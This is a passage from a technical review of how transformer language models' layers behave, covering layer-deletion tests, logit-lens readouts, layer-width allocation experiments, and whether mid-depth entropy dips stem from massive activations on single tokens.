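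Suppose the first layer only applied the same rotation to every token's vector, putting it into the coordinates that later layers use. A rotation is reversible and preserves singular values and distances between vectors, so the effective rank, entropy and intrinsic dimension would be the same before and after the layer, and a linear probe would do equally well on both sides. Without the rotation, however, every later layer would receive its input in the wrong coordinates, and the predictions would fail. A deletion test would rank this layer as the most important in the model, although its computation is very simple and adds no information.

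Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell, so this information was easiest to read where deleting a layer did the least harm. Higher effective rank also doesn't always mean greater importance. In the Swift-SVD measurements on Mistral-7B, the more important layers tended to have lower effective rank.

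### How the ranking of layers changes with the scoring method

A layer's apparent importance also depends on how researchers score the damaged model. On a multiple-choice test, they can compute the probability the model gives to each option and take the most probable as its answer, without having the model write anything. They can also let it write a full response and check the answer at the end.

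Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, compared these methods on MMLU, the 57-subject test. They deleted layers one at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With two versions of likelihood scoring, deleting the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the models had to write their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

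One likely reason is that errors accumulate in a written answer, while a model's ranking of four options can stay the same despite a fair amount of disturbance. If deleting layers leaves each token unchanged with probability 0.99, a 200-token solution comes out unchanged only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of the time. Models can often recover from an altered word, so the real effect should be milder, but small faults in deep layers have many more chances to do harm in a long solution than in a multiple-choice answer.

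Song and colleagues also deleted layers on several other tasks:

| Task | Scoring | Model | Layers whose deletion hurts most | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | likelihood | LLaMA-3.1-8B | early | 0.3 |
| Looking up a value by its key | likelihood | LLaMA-3.1-8B | first few | 0.8 |
| Looking up a value by its key | likelihood | LLaMA-1 7B | first two, with smaller falls at 8 and 10 | 0.6 |
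| MathQA (mathematics questions with options) | likelihood | LLaMA-3.1-8B | early, continuing into the middle | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | written answer | Qwen3-8B | certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | over 0.5 |
| GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning | written answer | LLaMA-3.1-8B | early and middle | about 0.6 |

They conclude that retrieval and knowledge depend on shallow layers and reasoning on middle and deep ones. The table supports this only in part, because the task and the scoring method change together. The MMLU comparison is better evidence about the effect of scoring because it keeps the questions the same. The GSM8K results are also inconsistent about which depths matter. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the worst damage was in the early and middle layers, and they describe the deeper layers as having only a stabilizing role there.

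The Qwen3-8B result shows sharp drops in accuracy at particular layers, not a smooth rise in importance with depth. Removing any one of certain attention heads from layer 35, the final layer (counting from zero), cut accuracy by about 0.6. Damage to this layer affects every token the model writes, including those that format and end the answer, so the drop may reflect corrupted output as much as lost reasoning.

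Even so, the MMLU result weakens the claim that models barely need their middle and deep layers. An engineer who tests a compressed model only with likelihood scores could remove layers that the model needs to generate text.

### Answers read from intermediate layers

A more drastic intervention is to apply the model's output step to an earlier layer $\ell$, as Yuan and colleagues did. The step consists of a normalization and a matrix $W_U$, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

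$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big),$$

where the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Researchers call this the logit lens. It is equivalent to deleting all the layers after $\ell$ at once.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to several model families. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was above 10,000 in the early layers and fell to between 10 and 25 at the end. In several models, the sharpest improvement came in the last 15% of the depth. On four multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply.

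By contrast, linear probes trained on each layer for the same kind of question did best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth and then got worse.

These results are compatible because a probe can learn to use whichever directions hold the relevant features, while $W_U$ is a fixed matrix that training has fitted to the last layer's vectors. Features in directions that $W_U$ doesn't use have no effect on $p^{(\ell)}$. In the first half of a model, features useful for the answer can therefore build up without improving $p^{(\ell)}$, and later layers then have to convert them into scores for particular tokens.

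Lad and colleagues found signs of this conversion in the feed-forward weights. They looked for "prediction neurons", units whose output strongly raises the probability of a few tokens. These neurons began to appear around the middle of the models and were most common at about 85% of the depth. The gap between intermediate and final predictions closed fastest where the number of prediction neurons grew. In the last few layers, units that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumbered prediction neurons.

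Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report other changes at similar depths. The vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen 40–60% of the way through the model. In the last 15% of layers, many attention heads in models with rotary position encoding (a common way of marking word order) focus sharply on one position, such as the previous token. The researchers suggest that this lets the model add detail about individual tokens to a general summary it has already formed.

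Most of this evidence shows only that changes coincide, but Lad and colleagues intervened directly by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the final predictions more concentrated than repeating an earlier block did. This suggests that late layers sharpen a prediction that is already present.

The late rise in accuracy therefore shows when the answer reaches a form that the output step can read, but gives little evidence of when the model first has the information. The rise also has exceptions, such as the questions on which Yuan and colleagues got better answers from earlier layers.

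### Training models with unequal layers

Deletion tests how training divided the work among layers of equal size, but it doesn't show how large each layer should be. Amaefuna, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation*, similarly criticise existing layer scores for estimating sensitivity without offering a principled rule for distributing capacity. A more direct test is to train models from scratch with the same total number of parameters but different layer sizes. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) calls the usual equal width "an architectural convention rather than an evident optimum".

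The main support for large early and late layers comes from Wu, Sieberling and colleagues' *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026). They varied the width of whole layers, meaning how many entries of each token's vector a layer reads and writes. Attention and the feed-forward step shrink or grow together. The residual stream is as wide as the widest layer. A narrower layer, of width $d_\ell$, uses only the first $d_\ell$ entries, and the rest bypass it unchanged until a wider layer uses them.

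A layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width. To match a standard model with $L$ layers of width $d$, the widths must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell^2 = d^2.$$

The average of unequal numbers is always less than their root mean square, so the average width is smaller than $d$. This smaller average width reduces the computation attention requires and the memory needed for earlier tokens.

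Wu and colleagues compared five width profiles in 24-layer models with 500 million parameters: equal widths, wide ends with a narrow middle, a wide middle with narrow ends, steady widening and steady narrowing. They tried nine settings for each of the two profiles that change direction and three for each of the two that widen or narrow steadily. Wide ends consistently gave the lowest loss (the average prediction error per token). They had expected a wide middle to do best, because researchers often associate middle layers with meaning.

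They then trained models with wide ends at other sizes. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The perplexity column below is calculated from the two losses.

| Parameters | Loss, equal widths | Loss, wide ends | Change in perplexity | Change in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −2.2% | −3.2% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −3.8% | −3.7% |
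| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −3.5% | −2.6% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −2.5% | −2.5% |
| 3 billion, mixture of experts | 2.726 | 2.710 | −1.6% | −4.6% |

The improvement is consistent but small. At 2 billion parameters, average accuracy on 11 language tests rose from 56.1% to 57.2%, while the mixture-of-experts models tied at 57.8%.

Wu and colleagues also report a 22% reduction in compute, based on a different comparison. They fitted curves of loss against training compute and estimated that a model with wide early and late layers could reach the 2-billion-parameter baseline's loss of 2.751 with 77.8% of its compute. This model would be smaller and train on less text. The estimate counts arithmetic operations, not time. Current software and hardware favour layers of equal width, and Wu and colleagues say that achieving the reduction would require specially written code.

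### Where the narrow point falls

Wu and colleagues settled on an asymmetrical U, with the narrowest layer at 75% of the depth and 30% of the standard width. They tried several positions and widths for this layer in models with 200 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. No single combination was best at every size, but the trends were similar. In the 40-layer model, the narrowest layer is layer 30, with a width of 480 instead of 1,600. Because a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, this layer has about 9% of the parameters of a standard one.

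Their rules also make the first and last layers equally wide and change the width by a constant factor per layer on each side of the narrow point. Solving for the 40-layer model gives end layers about 3,000 entries wide, nearly twice the standard width. The first third of the layers then holds about 60% of the parameters, the middle third 11% and the last third 29%.

It also gives the model a residual stream nearly twice as wide as the baseline's and lets early layers pass entries directly to late ones. In an experiment at 500 million parameters, Wu and colleagues filled the returning entries with zeros instead of the earlier values. The best loss was 3.124, compared with 3.099 for the full design and 3.138 for equal widths, so only about a third of the gain remained. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the bypass, and we can't credit all of it to a better distribution of capacity.

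At the narrowest layer of the 40-layer model, about 84% of the entries in the residual stream bypass the layer, so the stream may carry a lot of information there even though the layer is small. Good performance with small layers in this region shows that the model needs little computation there, but it doesn't show that the stream carries little information.

Another of Wu and colleagues' findings is hard to interpret for the same reason. They measured matrix-based entropy across depth. In the equal-width model, it fell to near zero in the middle layers, which is the usual compression valley. It did not collapse in the model with wide ends, but they measured the whole wide stream, including the entries that bypass the narrow layers. The higher entropy could therefore come partly from information that early layers wrote and the middle layers left unchanged.

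### Rival results for the feed-forward step

Two other groups resized only the feed-forward step and reached different conclusions. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed this step from some layers and enlarged it in the others, keeping the total number of parameters almost the same. The layers that kept it formed one continuous band at the start, middle or end of the model, covering 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the layers.

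The table shows the best results, as average relative improvements over a standard model. The averages combine accuracy and perplexity from six tasks, or eight for the largest model. The largest model was tested only with bands of 70%.

| Model | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 million parameters, 12 layers | last 90% (+4.72%) | middle 90% (+4.35%) | middle 70% (+3.78%) |
| 570 million, 24 layers | middle 70% (+1.81%) | last 90% (+1.34%) | middle 50% (+0.70%) |
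| 570 million, 40 layers | first 90% (+3.41%) | middle 70% (+3.36%) | middle 90% (+2.62%) |
| 1.2 billion, 40 layers | middle 70% (+1.29%) | first 70% (+0.69%) | last 70% (+0.52%) |

Concentrating the feed-forward parameters in the middle 70% of layers is the most reliable choice, though it came first in only two of the four models. Concentrating them in 10% or 30% of the layers usually made the model worse than the standard design, wherever those layers were. These results suggest that models can do without the feed-forward step in the outermost layers, but they do not support concentrating the parameters in a narrow central band.

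Ikeda and colleagues also computed an importance score for every layer, which was high in the middle and low at both ends. They divided each configuration's loss of performance equally among the layers without a feed-forward step, then averaged over configurations. This method would give the middle layers higher scores even if position made no difference. Central layers lose the feed-forward step almost only in configurations with narrow bands, which do badly for another reason. The outermost layers also lose it in the 70% and 90% configurations, many of which beat the standard model, so the outermost layers' scores are lower.

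Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026), in *Tapered Language Models*, kept the feed-forward step in every layer and varied its width. They divided the layers of a 440-million-parameter model into three equal groups, then widened the step in one group and narrowed it in the other two. Perplexity was 15.96 with a wide early group, 16.28 with equal widths, 16.61 with a wide middle group and 17.29 with a wide late group.

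These figures are exponentials of the losses 2.77, 2.79, 2.81 and 2.85, which are rounded to two decimals. The early group's advantage over equal widths is therefore 0.02 in loss, but with rounding it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. The harm from a wide late group is clearer.

Bayat and colleagues then reduced the width gradually from 1.5 times the standard in the first layer to 0.5 times in the last. With a cosine curve, perplexity dropped to 14.44, a much larger gain. A straight line between the same end points gave 15.96. The two sets of widths differ by at most about 11% of the standard width, yet the gap in loss between them is five times the gap between the straight line and equal widths. It is hard to see how such a small change in width could have so large an effect, and some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

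Their larger experiments show a smaller but fairly consistent benefit. They trained four types of model at 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with and without the cosine taper. Average accuracy on common-sense tests rose in all eight pairs, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. For the standard transformer, perplexity on WikiText fell by 2.0% at the smaller size and 1.3% at the larger.

To explain this, Bayat and colleagues measured the angle between each feed-forward output and the vector already in the residual stream. In GPT-2 models, the two became more aligned through the second half of the network, so late layers tended to reinforce existing content instead of adding new directions. The researchers excluded the first and last layers from this measurement, although deletion experiments most often identify those layers as the most important.

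### How far the set-ups explain the conflict

Each of the three studies found a design that beat equal widths, but the designs have different shapes. The last row of this table gives the share of the resized parameters in each third of the layers, calculated from the rules that define each design.

| | Wu and colleagues | Ikeda and colleagues | Bayat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized part | whole layers | feed-forward step, present or absent | feed-forward step, wider or narrower |
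| Held fixed | depth and total parameters | depth, total parameters and width of the residual stream | depth, total parameters, compute and width of the residual stream |
| Shapes compared with equal widths | wide ends, wide middle, widening, narrowing | one band at the start, middle or end | wide early, middle or late group; smooth narrowing |
| Preferred shape | wide ends | band over the middle 70% | smooth narrowing |
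| First, middle and last third | 60%, 11%, 29% | 26%, 48%, 26% | 47%, 33%, 20% |

Neither feed-forward study tried wide ends with a narrow middle, so neither contradicts the claim that this shape is best. Wu and colleagues found that wide ends outperformed both a wide middle and steady narrowing, but they also resized attention and allowed entries to bypass narrow layers. They attribute their disagreement with Ikeda and colleagues to having resized whole layers rather than only the feed-forward step. That is plausible, since a layer might need a large feed-forward step and little attention, or the reverse.

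This explanation can't account for the disagreement between Ikeda and Bayat, whose groups resized the same step. Much of that disagreement comes from how they define "the middle". Ikeda's successful band covers 70% of the layers, while Bayat's unsuccessful one covers a third. A 30% band tested by Ikeda and colleagues also usually did worse than the standard model. Bayat and colleagues add that removing the step changes the model's effective depth, while narrowing it does not.

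Model depth may explain some of the remaining difference. In Ikeda's 12-layer and 24-layer models, bands at the start did worse than bands in the middle or at the end. In the 40-layer model with 570 million parameters, three of the five best configurations were bands at the start, which is closer to Bayat's result.

The studies agree most about the late layers. A wide late group was the worst choice in Bayat's test, and Wu's preferred design has half as many parameters in the last third of the layers as in the first third. Bands at the end did well in Ikeda's smaller models but were the worst of the three positions at 1.2 billion parameters. The conflict over the middle is harder to resolve because Wu's result depends heavily on the bypass. A useful next experiment would make the feed-forward step wide at the ends and narrow in the middle while keeping attention and the residual stream at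 their standard width.

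## Whether the dip in entropy comes from the text or from one token

In the middle layers of many decoders, the matrix-based entropy of a prompt falls close to zero, which some researchers take as a sign that the model is compressing the text. In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported that entropy falls at the layer where the vector of a single token becomes extremely large. The token is usually the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker with no content of its own that many models place before the text. Entropy could therefore fall even if the vectors of the text stayed the same.

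Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the usual definition, under which a model has them if the largest entry in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median entry. They occur in a few fixed positions of the hidden-state vector and stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers.

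### How one long vector lowers the entropy

Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector, $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. With $\theta_i$ for the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$, the alignment of the other tokens with the first is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 0 if they are all perpendicular to it and 1 if they all lie on its line. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value satisfies

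$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the most that the matrix $X$ can stretch any vector of length 1, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge \lVert Xv \rVert^2$ for every such $v$. When $v$ points along $x_0$, the entries of $Xv$ are the projections of the tokens onto that direction. The first token contributes $M$ to the squared length and the others together contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

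The squares of all the singular values add up to $M + R$. Writing $c = M/R$, the anisotropy is therefore at least

$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1},$$

and this value can go straight into the entropy limit given in the first section. As the first token grows, $c$ goes to infinity, $p$ goes to 1 and the limit goes to zero. This happens even when $\alpha = 0$, so the other tokens need not resemble the first one or each other.

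For example, a prompt might have a first token of length 1,000 and 99 text tokens of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. The table shows four ways of measuring this prompt.

| Vectors measured | Anisotropy | Effective rank, squared | Effective rank, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| All 100, after subtracting their average | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| The 99 text tokens only | 0.0101 | 99 | 99 |
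| All 100, each scaled to length 1 | 0.0100 | 100 | 100 |

Dropping the first token raises the squared effective rank from 1 to 99, although the text vectors have not changed. Subtracting the average doesn't remove the outlier's effect, because the average moves only a hundredth of the way towards the outlier. Shorter outliers also lower the squared effective rank, to about 1.1 at a length of 100 and about 20 at a length of 10.

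With the outlier included, entropy also hardly responds to how the text vectors are arranged. In the example, where they are as varied as possible, the entropy is 0.0015. In the least varied case, with all 99 text vectors along one line that is still perpendicular to the first token, it would be 0.0010. The two values would look the same on a plot of entropy against depth.

### Where the long vector comes from

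Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps, mainly feed-forward, write the extreme values into the residual stream. The middle layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries, so the values persist. Near the end, one or a few steps cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the values appear in layers 4 and 5 and disappear in layers 27 and 28. This would produce the pattern that researchers report, in which entropy falls suddenly, stays low for many layers and recovers late.

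The feed-forward step in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the output in the affected entries is close to $\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the token's normalized vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. A token whose vector points along $s$ gets a huge output, while most tokens get very little. The affected entries all have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together.

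The resulting vectors are nearly constant, and Sun and colleagues describe them as implicit parameters of the model. A direction dominated by such a vector can therefore contain almost no information about the text.

### The evidence for the link

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six decoders on school mathematics problems. The length of the BOS vector grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold, typically within the first few layers, and entropy fell at the same depth.

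Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention while adding little content, also appeared there. The researchers counted an attention head as sinking if it gave the BOS token at least 30% of its attention on average. The share of sinking heads rose to nearly 100% in the middle layers.

To test how closely the curves move together, they standardized each curve and calculated its changes from layer to layer. Changes in the length of the BOS vector had a correlation of −0.9 (±0.18 across models) with changes in entropy, and 0.58 (±0.25) with changes in the share of sinking heads one layer later.

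The theorem guarantees low entropy once the BOS vector is long enough, so the correlation of −0.9 mostly confirms that real BOS vectors are long enough. The weaker correlation with attention sinks is a more independent finding, because the theorem doesn't involve attention.

In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy almost equals its theoretical limit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that massive activations are the main cause of the shape, which seems right for entropy over all tokens. But when $M$ is thousands of times larger than $R$, the limit is close to zero for any arrangement of the text vectors, so the match doesn't show how those vectors are arranged.

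They also intervened directly. In Llama-3-8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the BOS token and left the rest of the model alone. The results were:

| | Intact model | Without that one contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Length of BOS vector relative to other tokens | over 100 times | at most about 2 times |
| Entropy in the middle layers | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads that sink to BOS | 85–100% | 0% |

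This is good causal evidence that the massive activation produces both the near-zero entropy and the sinks in this model. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, the massive activation builds up in stages over several layers. Removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, while removing all of them eliminated it. In some models, sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

How much compression remains after the intervention depends on the unit of entropy, which the paper does not make clear. Wu and colleagues, who say they follow the paper's method, divide entropy by its maximum. On that scale, 0.4 to 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of about 6 to 10 for a prompt of 100 tokens. The text's representations would then be concentrated in far fewer directions than there are tokens, even without the outlier. If the figures are in bits, the effective rank is only 1.3 to 1.4, and most of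 the compression would remain.

### Models that don't fit neatly

Llama-3-8B, the model used in the intervention, is an outlier in the correlations. Its BOS vector is very long in almost every layer, so there is little change across layers to correlate with anything. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say that this weakens the average correlation and increases its spread.

Gemma-7B produces the same imbalance by shortening the vectors of ordinary tokens while the BOS vector stays long. All its token vectors start out long, probably because of the embedding layer. The model lengthens the ordinary tokens' vectors again in the late layers.

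OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models are a useful test because their attention heads have a built-in alternative to sinks. Each head has a learned score that lets it direct attention to no token at all, so it shouldn't need the BOS token for this. The models still develop massive activations, low entropy and BOS sinks. In an appendix, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the built-in option can absorb attention but can't add a constant signal to the output, because it has no value vector, and that the model may use the BOS token for that. They don't test this hypothesis, and they checked the 120-billion-parameter version on only one prompt. In the 20-billion-parameter version, sink strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because the layers alternate between full attention and attention to nearby tokens.

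The long vector produced by a massive activation isn't always on the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B it falls on the first full stop. If a BOS token comes first, the massive activation moves there. Excluding the first position therefore doesn't reliably exclude massive activations.

### The case for a real mechanism

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't regard the dip as a measurement error. They propose that massive activations divide a decoder's work into three phases:

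| Phase | Approximate depth | Attention | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | spreads over many tokens | no token dominates |
| Compress | 20–85% | goes mostly to the BOS token | BOS vector over 1,000 times longer than the rest |
| Refine | 85–100% | focuses on particular positions, such as the previous token | BOS vector less than 10 times longer than the rest |

In the first phase, each token gathers context from the others. Too much of this averaging would make all the token vectors alike, so the model needs a way to stop. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. But it can attend to the BOS token, whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream.

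The attention patterns support this account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured mixing as the average entropy of each token's attention weights. This entropy was above 0.7 in the early layers and then dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4. Bloom-1.7B, the only one of the six models without rotary position encoding, resumed mixing in the last phase instead of focusing on particular positions.

The account is less convincing about compression. If sinks stop tokens from mixing, they should help keep the text vectors distinct, which would preserve their entropy. The fall in the entropy of the whole prompt would then be a side effect of the long BOS vector, not evidence that the model summarizes the text. The further claim that this compression helps with classification and search needs evidence about the text vectors, which entropy over all tokens can't provide.

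A further problem is that sinks can occur without massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations while keeping the sinks by changing how models normalize vectors. They report that models predict text equally well when either one is suppressed. Sinks can therefore limit mixing without producing the dip. Sun and colleagues instead explain sinks as a way to bias some heads towards nearby tokens, and they attribute the usual overlap with massive activations to the design of current transformers.

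Deleting massive activations from a finished model may still be unsafe. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe earlier work in which removing individual weights that create these activations could severely damage a model's predictions. A model can come to depend on massive activations even if a differently designed model would never have needed them.

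### What remains without the outliers

Delisle and Tan give the most direct figures on excluding tokens. They took the middle layer of several models, pooled about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, subtracted the average and computed the anisotropy. They then repeated the calculation without the first position of each passage, and again without any special tokens such as BOS. These are the results for passages of up to 128 tokens, in percent:

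| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without first position or special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77 | 67 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token added | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with a BOS token, the first position accounts for almost all of the effect. In Gemma, the dominant direction appears only when the BOS token is present. But in Pythia, in Qwen and in Llama without a BOS token, one direction still accounts for about 90% or more of the variance after the first position is removed.

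The remaining dominance could come from other outliers, as with the full stop in Mistral. Very few would be enough, because if one token in 10,000 has a vector 1,000 times longer than the rest, its direction holds about 99% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan tested this in Qwen3-8B by removing tokens according to length instead of position. With a cutoff of five times the median length, they removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or roughly one in every 128-token passage. Anisotropy changed as follows:

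| Layer of Qwen3-8B (counting from 0, of 36) | All tokens | Without the longest 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 7.9% |

With all tokens included, the two earlier layers look far more concentrated than the late one. Without the outliers, they are slightly less concentrated than the late one, so there is no sign of a mid-depth peak in anisotropy among the ordinary tokens. Three layers are too few to establish the whole profile, but they do show that under 1% of the tokens can reverse the comparison between middle and late layers.

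The effect of text length also points to a few outliers per passage. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the dominant direction held 88% of the variance in 128-token passages, 67% in 512-token passages and 33% in contexts of 2,049 tokens. If ordinary tokens were concentrated along that direction, its share should not fall so much in longer passages.

Scaling every token's vector to the same length also limits the outliers, and it doesn't require deciding which tokens to drop. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, did this for Qwen3-0.6B on about 31,000 tokens. Unlike the direct measure, the squared measure subtracts the average vector first.

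| Measure | Layer 14 of 28, raw | Layer 14, scaled | Last layer, raw | Last layer, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropy | 0.995 | 0.058 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Effective rank, squared | 1.06 | 309 | 193 | 192 |
| Effective rank, direct | 120 | 718 | 771 | 765 |

On the squared measure, scaling moves the middle layer from far below the last layer to clearly above it. On the direct measure, the middle layer stays below the last, but the gap shrinks from a factor of six to about 6%. Scaling therefore removes the deep dip under both measures, but which layer comes out slightly higher depends on the formula.

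*The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does report a dip after leaving out the token with the longest vector. The study used the hidden states of Qwen3-32B to choose instruction files for an AI agent, and looked for the layer with the lowest entropy. Without that token, entropy fell from 4.01 to 1.83, reaching its lowest point about 70% of the way through the model. In natural logarithms, this is a fall from about 55 directions to 6. A second outlier could have contributed, since the study dropped only one token. But a massive activation normally keeps entropy low from the early layers onwards, so a low point this late suggests that something else is happening to the text vectors.

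Chen and colleagues also found that this layer worked well for matching tasks with instruction files after they trained two linear maps on its vectors. Comparing the raw vectors worked poorly. This somewhat supports the idea that a milder, later compression of the text exists and is useful.

### What would decide between the readings

The dip can be hard to interpret in experiments that leave the outliers in. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a dip in effective rank in 14 decoders on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, after subtracting the average token vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest point was near 11% of the depth, which on Eliasof's scale is the output of layer 4. Sun and colleagues found that the massive activation begins to form at this layer, so the dip in this model may reflect the outlier more than the question and its answers.

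Eliasof's interventions nevertheless give some information about the text. Keeping only the strongest quarter or half of the directions disrupted the model's later comparison of the answer options more near the low point than three layers earlier or later. This procedure keeps whatever direction the massive activation dominates, so the damage must come from losing weaker ones. In another experiment, Eliasof replaced only the vectors of one answer option at the low point with those of a different option, and the new option became the model's top choice in about one example in ten. The text vectors therefore still carry differences that later layers use, even where the effective rank of the whole prompt is lowest.

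A better test would repeat the Llama-3-8B intervention and compute entropy over the text tokens alone, at every layer, before and after removing the massive activation. If the dip is an artefact, text-only entropy should dip little or not at all in the intact model and barely change after the intervention. If massive activations help the model compress the text, text-only entropy should dip in the intact model and rise when they are removed. If sinks mainly prevent mixing, text-only entropy should fall after the intervention, because the tokens would start to average together. The test should identify outliers by length, since selecting them by position would miss some, and report both versions of effective rank.

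The same measurement on models trained without massive activations would show whether text compression depends on them. Massive activations are a real feature of these models and may help to control attention, but so far the published figures suggest that the near-zero entropy comes mostly from including a few very long vectors in the calculation. It is still unclear whether the text itself compresses. If it does, the result from Qwen3-32B suggests that the dip is smaller and reaches its lowest point in a later layer than the usual curves indicate.

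## Whether different measures give the same shape on the same model

Most of the conflicting profiles so far come from different models and different texts, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason they differ. Comparing several measures on one model and similar text comes closer to isolating the effect of the measure. Such comparisons are rare, but they suggest that changing the measure alone can turn a hump in the profile into a dip. This seems to happen in GPT-2 with two measures that are both called anisotropy.

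### Agreement that the formulas guarantee

Some measures agree because they are nearly the same quantity. Skean and colleagues define matrix-based entropy for any order $\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_j q_j^{\,\alpha},$$

where $q_j$ is again the share of the $j$-th squared singular value. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the entropy of the earlier sections, and its exponential is the squared effective rank. At $\alpha = 2$ the exponential is the participation ratio. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the exponential approaches the stable rank, which is 1 divided by the anisotropy.

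The participation ratio always lies between the stable rank and its square. If one direction holds 97% of the total, the stable rank is 1.03 and the participation ratio is at most 1.06. A low stable rank therefore implies a low participation ratio, so finding both at the same layer counts as a single result.

Skean and colleagues also computed measures that don't follow from the singular values in this way. Curvature is the average angle between one step and the next along the path of token vectors. With $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, it is

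$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-2} \arccos\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}.$$

The angle between successive steps is 0° for a straight path and 120° for perpendicular token vectors of equal length, because the cosine is then −1/2. Another measure, LiDAR, uses copies of passages altered with misspellings and split words. It scores how well a layer groups copies of the same passage and separates them from copies of other passages.

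During the training of Pythia-410M, curvature fell in the middle layers along with prompt entropy, and LiDAR scores were lowest there too. The curvature result is the most useful of these because a massive activation on the first token can hardly affect it. Curvature is averaged over all the angles in a passage, and only the first angle involves that token. The fall in curvature therefore suggests that the representations of the text tokens themselves change in the middle layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko, who proposed the curvature measure, reported in 2023 that it falls from the early to the middle layers of trained language models.

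Skean and colleagues then compared each measure with the embedding scores of the same layers. In Pythia-410M, almost every measure had a strong negative correlation with the scores, so layers with lower entropy gave better embeddings. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model has only 24 layers and the curves are smooth, so any two curves that turn near the middle will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The measures most closely related to the scores also differed between models. Curvature was among the strongest in Pythia, while LiDAR and dataset entropy were the strongest in BERT.

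### Opposite shapes in GPT-2

For some models, Razzhigaev and colleagues measured anisotropy as both the variance share and the average cosine, with and without subtracting the average vector. The main text of their paper describes this comparison but doesn't report the results.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, published average cosines for every layer of the 12-layer GPT-2, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from 128-token Wikipedia passages. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate of the vectors, so the average splits exactly into contributions from individual coordinates. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

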